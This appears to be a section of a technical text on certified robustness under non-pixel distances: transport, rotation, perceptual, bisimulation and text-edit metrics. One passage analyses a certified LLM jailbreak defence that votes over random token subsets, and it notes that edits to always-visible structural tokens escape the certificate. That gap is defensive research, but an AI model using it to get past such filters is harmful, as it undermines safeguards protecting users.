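The certificate formula works with any distance between inputs, so one can address the failures of pixel norms by choosing a distance that makes harmless changes small. The coupling bound then needs a new proof, because a Lipschitz constant or noise calculation for the Euclidean norm doesn't apply to the new distance. Each substitute also requires an assumption that the norm didn't need.

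### Moving brightness between pixels

The Wasserstein distance can also serve as an input metric for images, where it measures how much pixel brightness must move, and how far, to turn one image into another. In *Wasserstein Smoothing*, Levine and Feizi (2019) published what they believed was the first certified defence for this distance. They divide every pixel value by the image's total, so the values add up to 1. Shifting a whole image by one pixel then has distance 1 at any resolution, provided nothing leaves the frame.

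In their proof, Levine and Feizi describe a change by its *flow*, the amount of brightness that crosses each boundary between neighbouring pixels. Suppose a row of three pixels changes from (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) to (0.4, 0.3, 0.3). Then 0.1 must cross each of the two boundaries, and the total, 0.2, is the Wasserstein distance, W1. In a two-dimensional image, many flows produce the same change because brightness can take different routes. Levine and Feizi show that the smallest total flow equals W1 when the distance between two pixels is the number of horizontal and vertical steps between them.

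The smoothed classifier adds independent Laplace noise with standard deviation σ to every flow instead of every pixel. Take two images at distance ρ and describe each by a flow from the same uniform grey image. One can choose these flows to differ by exactly ρ in the sum norm. With the noise added, any given flow is at most e^(√2ρ/σ) times as likely for one image as for the other. Equal noisy flows give equal noisy images, so the label probabilities obey the same limit. This is the privacy inequality of Lecuyer and colleagues with γ = 0, and the top label is safe if

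p_A ≥ e^(2√2ρ/σ) · p_B.

On the MNIST digits, the best noise level certified at least half of the test images at a distance of 0.0132, now using straight-line distance between pixels. This distance allows 1.3% of the brightness to move by one pixel, whereas shifting the whole digit by one pixel requires 76 times the distance. On CIFAR-10, the best median certified distance was 0.000223, and a one-pixel shift is about 4,500 times as far. The new distance is a sensible way to measure small shifts, but these certificates don't cover even a one-pixel shift of the whole image. On MNIST, the attack needed a median distance about a hundred times the certified one, so the certificates may be very loose, the attack weak, or both.

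Flow noise preserves more of the image than pixel noise. Levine and Feizi consider the total brightness of a square patch. In a 10 by 10 pixel patch, independent pixel noise gives this total a variance of 100σ². Flow noise inside the patch cancels, so the variance is only 40σ², from the 40 boundaries around its edge. Laplace noise on pixels reached a median certified distance of only 0.0062 on MNIST.

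The new assumption is that brightness can move between pixels but its total stays fixed. In colour images, each channel's total must also stay fixed, so the certificate doesn't cover a change to warmer light.

### Rotations and changes of brightness

A rotation has a single parameter, its angle, so the distance between an image and its rotated copy can be that angle, with all other images infinitely far away. To certify a classifier for this distance, one can rotate the input by random Gaussian angles and take a vote over the classifier's predictions. The total rotation angles for the original and rotated images follow Gaussians whose means differ by the attacker's rotation, so the Neyman-Pearson argument from randomized smoothing applies in one dimension. The certified radius is still σΦ⁻¹(p), but in degrees. With σ = 10° and p = 0.9, it is 12.8°, regardless of image size.

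The same calculation works for adding a constant to every pixel value. With σ = 0.1 and p = 0.9, the certificate covers a brightness change of 0.128, about 50 times the change that a Euclidean certificate of radius 1 covers on a 224×224 colour image.

The proof requires transformations to combine exactly, so rotating an image by 10° and then by 5° must give the same image as rotating it by 15°. Brightness changes satisfy this until some values reach black or white, but rotations of pixel images don't, because the software has to interpolate between pixels, and interpolating twice blurs the image twice.

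Half-pixel shifts show how large this error can be. Suppose a white vertical line one pixel wide crosses a black image. With linear interpolation, shifting the image sideways by half a pixel spreads the line over two columns of brightness ½, and a second half-pixel shift in the same direction spreads it over three columns of brightness ¼, ½ and ¼. A single whole-pixel shift leaves the line sharp. On a 224×224 colour image, the result of the two half-pixel shifts is about 16 away from the result of the single shift in Euclidean distance. A certifier has to bound this error for every allowed transformation and then show that the classifier tolerates it, so it still needs a norm. The certificate also applies only if the attacker does nothing but rotate the image, so it doesn't cover a rotated image with even one pixel changed.

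### Learned perceptual distances

Perceptual metrics compare the features that a neural network extracts from two images. LPIPS uses a convolutional network. DreamSim, a later metric, combines three vision transformers and defines the distance as 1 minus the cosine similarity between the two images' features.

LPIPS and DreamSim agree with people better than pixel norms do, but an attacker can fool the neural networks they use. *LipSim* (Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues, 2023) tested DreamSim on a dataset in which people had judged which of two variations looked more like a reference image. DreamSim agreed with people 96.16% of the time. After attacks that changed the reference by a Euclidean length of 0.5, it agreed 46.27% of the time, and at length 2 only 0.93%. In another test, attacks of length 1 on 500 ImageNet photographs produced an average DreamSim distance of about 0.6 between the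 originals and the altered copies, a value otherwise typical of visibly different images. Earlier work cited in *LipSim* found that LPIPS is vulnerable too, even to shifting an image by one pixel. If DreamSim were the input metric, a certificate of radius 0.3 would fail to cover many changes that nobody can see.

Ghazanfari and colleagues propose LipSim, a metric that uses a 1-Lipschitz network to imitate DreamSim, with every feature vector scaled to length 1. If an image changes by δ, its features move by at most ‖δ‖, so its cosine distance to any fixed image changes by at most ‖δ‖. For unit vectors, the cosine distance is half the squared Euclidean distance, so the LipSim distance between an image and its altered copy is at most ‖δ‖²/2. For a change of length 1, this distance can't exceed 0.5, so LipSim can't reach the average of 0.6 seen for DreamSim.

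LipSim can also certify which of two variations, x₀ and x₁, is closer to the reference. One variation's lead in similarity over the other is a dot product between the reference's features and f(x₀) − f(x₁), so the certified radius is that lead divided by ‖f(x₀) − f(x₁)‖. The most robust version based on DreamSim agreed with people 82.89% of the time. Its choice both agreed with people and was certified in 66.39% of cases at radius 0.14, 44.90% at 0.28 and 23.46% at 0.42. These radii are Euclidean, so the proof that the perceptual metric is stable still depends on a pixel norm.

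Using LipSim as the input metric of another model is straightforward if that model sees only the features. If its output distribution moves by at most L in W1 per unit of feature distance, then

W1(M(x), M(x′)) ≤ L‖f(x) − f(x′)‖.

The certificate's meaning for people depends on whether images with similar features look similar, and the Lipschitz property doesn't show that they do. For example, a network that returns the same vector for every image is also 1-Lipschitz. The distance between any two images would then be 0, and the certificate would force the model to treat all images alike.

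### Bisimulation metrics for control

For a policy, two states are similar if the same actions earn similar rewards and lead to similar states. That definition is circular, but it still determines a distance. Ferns, Panangaden and Precup (2012), in *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a paper first presented in 2004, constructed it as the solution of a fixed-point equation. In its usual unscaled form the equation is

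d(s, s′) = maxₐ ( |r(s, a) − r(s′, a)| + γ W1_d(P(s, a), P(s′, a)) ).

Here r is the reward, P is the distribution of the next state, and W1_d is the Wasserstein distance with d itself as the metric between states. Earlier sections applied the Kantorovich lifting to a model's outputs; here it applies to the environment's transitions. *A Kernel Perspective on Behavioural Metrics for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) restates why the equation has exactly one solution. Applying the right-hand side to two candidate distances shrinks the largest difference between them by a factor of γ, so applying it repeatedly from any starting distance converges to that solution.

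An example from Castro, Kastner and colleagues (2021), in *MICo*, has two states and one action. State A gives a reward of 1 and leads to A or B with equal chance. State B gives nothing and never leaves itself. The next state from B is always B, so only one coupling exists, and half of the time it pairs A with B. With γ = 0.9 and D = d(A, B),

D = 1 + 0.9 × ½ × D,

which gives D = 1.82. Starting from 0, the iteration produces 1, 1.45, 1.65 and so on. The value of a state is the expected discounted return from it, which is 1.82 for A and 0 for B. The metric equals the difference in value exactly.

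In general the metric is only an upper bound on the difference in values. Suppose A instead always moves to B, and B moves to A half of the time. The equation and its solution stay the same, but the values now differ by only 0.69. B's better prospects offset A's immediate reward, while the metric adds the two differences.

The optimal value V* is 1-Lipschitz in d by construction. If the values after n steps of planning are 1-Lipschitz, then by duality the expected next values differ by at most W1_d, and adding the reward difference gives the right-hand side of the equation. The values after n + 1 steps are therefore also 1-Lipschitz, and so is their limit V*.

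The same argument limits the harm from false observations. Suppose an optimal policy receives s′ when the true state is s. Its action is worth V*(s′) in s′, so in s it is worth at least V*(s′) − d(s, s′), which is at least V*(s) − 2d(s, s′). If the attacker can do this at every step with d(s, s′) ≤ ε, the total loss is at most 2ε/(1 − γ). This bound doesn't require a Lipschitz constant for the policy or the environment. At γ = 0.99 the loss is at most 200ε, so for ε = 0.05 it is at most 10 out of a possible 100.

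The distance d is hard to obtain because it requires the true rewards and transition probabilities, and each iteration solves a transport problem for every action and every pair of states. Dividing each of CartPole's four inputs into 20 intervals gives 160,000 states and about 13 billion pairs. An attacker who edits camera pixels can also create an image that no state of the environment would produce. Such an image has no rewards or transitions, so the equation does not define a distance for it.

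### What learned versions keep of the guarantee

*Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction* (Zhang, McAllister and colleagues, 2020) introduced Deep Bisimulation for Control (DBC), which trains an encoder so that distances between encoded images satisfy the fixed-point equation. Two views of a road that differ only in their clouds should then get nearly the same encoding. In a driving simulator, cars controlled by DBC travelled 179 metres on average, compared with 123 metres for the same learning algorithm without the metric.

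DBC's value bound includes a term for the learning error 𝓛, the largest mismatch between the learned and true distances over all pairs of states. The term is 2𝓛/((1 − γ)(1 − c)), where c is the weight on future differences, so it equals 20,000𝓛 when γ = c = 0.99. DBC scales its distances to lie between 0 and 1, so a mismatch of 0.005 on a single pair makes the bound vacuous. Training reduces the average squared mismatch on sampled pairs, which doesn't limit 𝓛.

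*Towards Robust Bisimulation Metric Learning* (Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong, 2021) identifies three shortcuts in DBC that violate the conditions under which earlier work proved that a unique metric exists. DBC uses W2 instead of W1, measures encodings with two different norms, and replaces the true transitions with a learned model. The paper also shows that encodings can collapse to a single point when rewards are rare. *Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric* (2026) explains this collapse by proving that if a policy's rewards are always zero, its bisimulation metric is zero for every pair of states. For example, a robot rewarded only for finding the door would learn that all positions are equivalent if it hadn't yet found the door.

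MICo avoids the search for the best coupling by drawing the two next states independently. Any coupling gives an upper bound, so the MICo distance still bounds the difference in value under the chosen policy. But it assigns a positive distance between a state and itself, because two independent runs from the same state can diverge. In the two-state example, A is 1.06 away from itself. Castro and colleagues subtract half of each state's self-distance before using the result to train features, which reduces the distance between A and B from 1.82 to 1.29. Their values still differ by 1.82, so the reduced distance is not an upper bound. On randomly generated environments, the reduced distance exceeded the value difference on average, which is useful for training but isn't a certificate.

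| Distance | What remains of the value bound |
|---|---|
| Exact bisimulation metric | Holds for optimal values at every pair of states |
| DBC | Holds up to the largest learning error, if a unique metric exists |
| MICo | Holds for the values of one policy |
| MICo with self-distances subtracted | Can fail |

DBC and MICo also average over the actions that the policy takes, whereas the exact metric uses the worst action. Their distance therefore compares the policy's behaviour in s with its behaviour in s′. If a false observation indicates s′ when the true state is s, the policy takes the action in s that it would normally take in s′, and the averaged distance doesn't bound the lost reward.

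Later work has improved the metrics without closing this gap. *Revisiting Bisimulation Metric for Robust Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) redefines the reward difference, adapts its weight during training, and proves convergence for the revised metric. *Task-Relevant Representation Decoupling for Visual Reinforcement Learning Generalization* (2026) proves a bound on value errors by assuming that the learned distance is within a fixed error of the true one. *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning* (Luo, Ni and colleagues, 2025) compared five learned metrics across 370 task configurations and found that training on the metric alone added little to an encoder's ability to filter out distractions. The best method on tasks without images owed much of its success to predicting its own next encoding and normalising its features.

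### Counting edits to text

Text has no natural norm, but one can count the changes between two texts. The *Levenshtein distance* is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one text into another. The *Hamming distance* is the number of positions where two texts have different words or tokens.

| Change | Characters edited | Words replaced | Same meaning? |
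|---|---|---|---|
| "film" becomes "fllm" | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| "film" becomes "movie" | 5 | 1 | Yes |
| "now" becomes "not" | 1 | 1 | No |

*Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) presents convolutional text classifiers with a Lipschitz constant of 1 in this distance. The method, LipsLev, divides each layer's output by that layer's Lipschitz constant, as *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) explains. Convolutions suit text edits because each of their outputs depends only on a short window of text. With windows of five characters, inserting a letter removes four windows and creates five. The other windows only change position, so a sum over all windows changes by at most the contributions of nine windows, however long the text is.

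On AG-News, a collection of news articles sorted by topic, LipsLev certified 38.80% of texts as correctly classified under any one-character edit, and 13.93% under any two. It needs a single run of the network and is about 10,000 times faster than earlier verifiers. The method assumes that a few edits don't change the right answer. That is reasonable for the topic of an article, but not for a model that checks medical instructions, where one edit can turn "now" into "not".

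Most certificates for language models measure input changes in tokens. *CluCERT* (2025) defines its radius as the number of tokens that can be replaced without changing the model's prediction. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) certifies a decision on whether a prompt is harmful by showing the model random subsets of the prompt's meaningful tokens and taking a vote over its answers.

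A shared-noise coupling shows how large such a radius can be. Use the same random subset for the original and the altered prompt. If the attacker replaces r of N tokens and the model sees k, the two runs are identical whenever the subset misses all r replacements. The label distributions therefore differ in TV by at most

1 − C(N − r, k)/C(N, k),

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k tokens from N. With a unanimous vote, the decision is safe if this is below ½. A model that sees 5 of 50 tokens can then withstand 6 replacements, but a model that sees 25 of 50 can't withstand even one. Seeing fewer tokens enlarges the possible radius and makes the prompt harder to judge. The method also separates structural tokens from meaningful ones. If the structural tokens always stay in view, an edit to one of them reaches the model every time, and this calculation doesn't cover it.

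### Synonyms and embeddings

Synonym sets limit word replacements by meaning instead of by number. Each word has a list of permitted substitutes, and two texts are close if substitutions from these lists can turn one into the other. Checking every variant is infeasible because a sentence of 20 words with 5 options each has about 10^14 versions.

Random substitution gives a coupling between the original and altered texts by replacing each word with a random member of its synonym set before classification. If the sets divide the vocabulary into separate groups, a word and its synonyms share the same set, so both texts produce exactly the same distribution of inputs to the classifier. The shift is therefore zero however many words the attacker replaces with synonyms.

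Real synonym groups overlap. "Bright" can mean "clever" or "shiny", but "clever" doesn't mean "shiny". If a word and its substitute each have a set of five synonyms and the sets share only four, their random replacements can match at most 80% of the time. The whole texts then match with probability at most 0.51 after three such substitutions and 0.41 after four, so even a unanimous vote certifies only three. The guarantee also depends on how the synonym lists were written, since a swap that is harmless in a film review may change the meaning of a contract.

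An embedding distance avoids lists by comparing the vectors that an encoder E computes from two texts. Suppose a certificate guarantees the same decision whenever ‖E(x) − E(x′)‖ ≤ m. An attacker changes words, so the certificate covers k replaced words only if someone has proved that each replacement moves the embedding by at most K, with kK ≤ m. Koomullil gives a hypothetical query in which replacing one word with a synonym moves the embedding by 0.35, but the decision is stable only for shifts up to 0.10. Any valid K for that encoder is at least 0.35, so the certificate wouldn't cover even one replaced word. As with sampled gradients, measuring more pairs can't prove an upper limit on how far a replacement moves the embedding.

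For a transformer encoder, K has the problems with attention described earlier. Because the vocabulary is finite, a constant exists for texts of limited length, but the available bounds on it can be extremely large. *Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* (2026) assumes a Lipschitz constant for each module, and the output shift it allows is proportional to that constant, so the quality of the certificate depends on the value supplied.

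### What must be proved about the map

Several of these distances compare φ(x) with φ(x′), where φ is a map such as an encoder or a perceptual network. A guarantee in terms of φ is useful in practice only if two conditions hold. First, we must know how far an attacker's possible changes can move φ(x), or we can't tell which changes the certificate covers. Second, φ must clearly separate inputs that need different answers, or the certificate will guarantee similar outputs for them.

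Levine and Feizi prove the first property for transport distance by exact algebra on flows. LipSim gets it from the design of its network, but only for small Euclidean changes. Neither proves the second property. Two different digits can be close in transport distance, and LipSim's agreement with human judgments has only been measured on a test set. The exact bisimulation metric has the second property for control, because states with very different optimal values can't be close. A learned encoder loses this guarantee wherever its distance is wrong.

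Random tests can miss such places, just as sampled gradients can miss the steepest part of a network, but an attacker searches for them. DreamSim's agreement with human judgments fell sharply under such a search. Ruling out these errors requires a bound on φ over every input the attacker can reach. When φ is a large network, finding that bound is no easier than bounding the original model.
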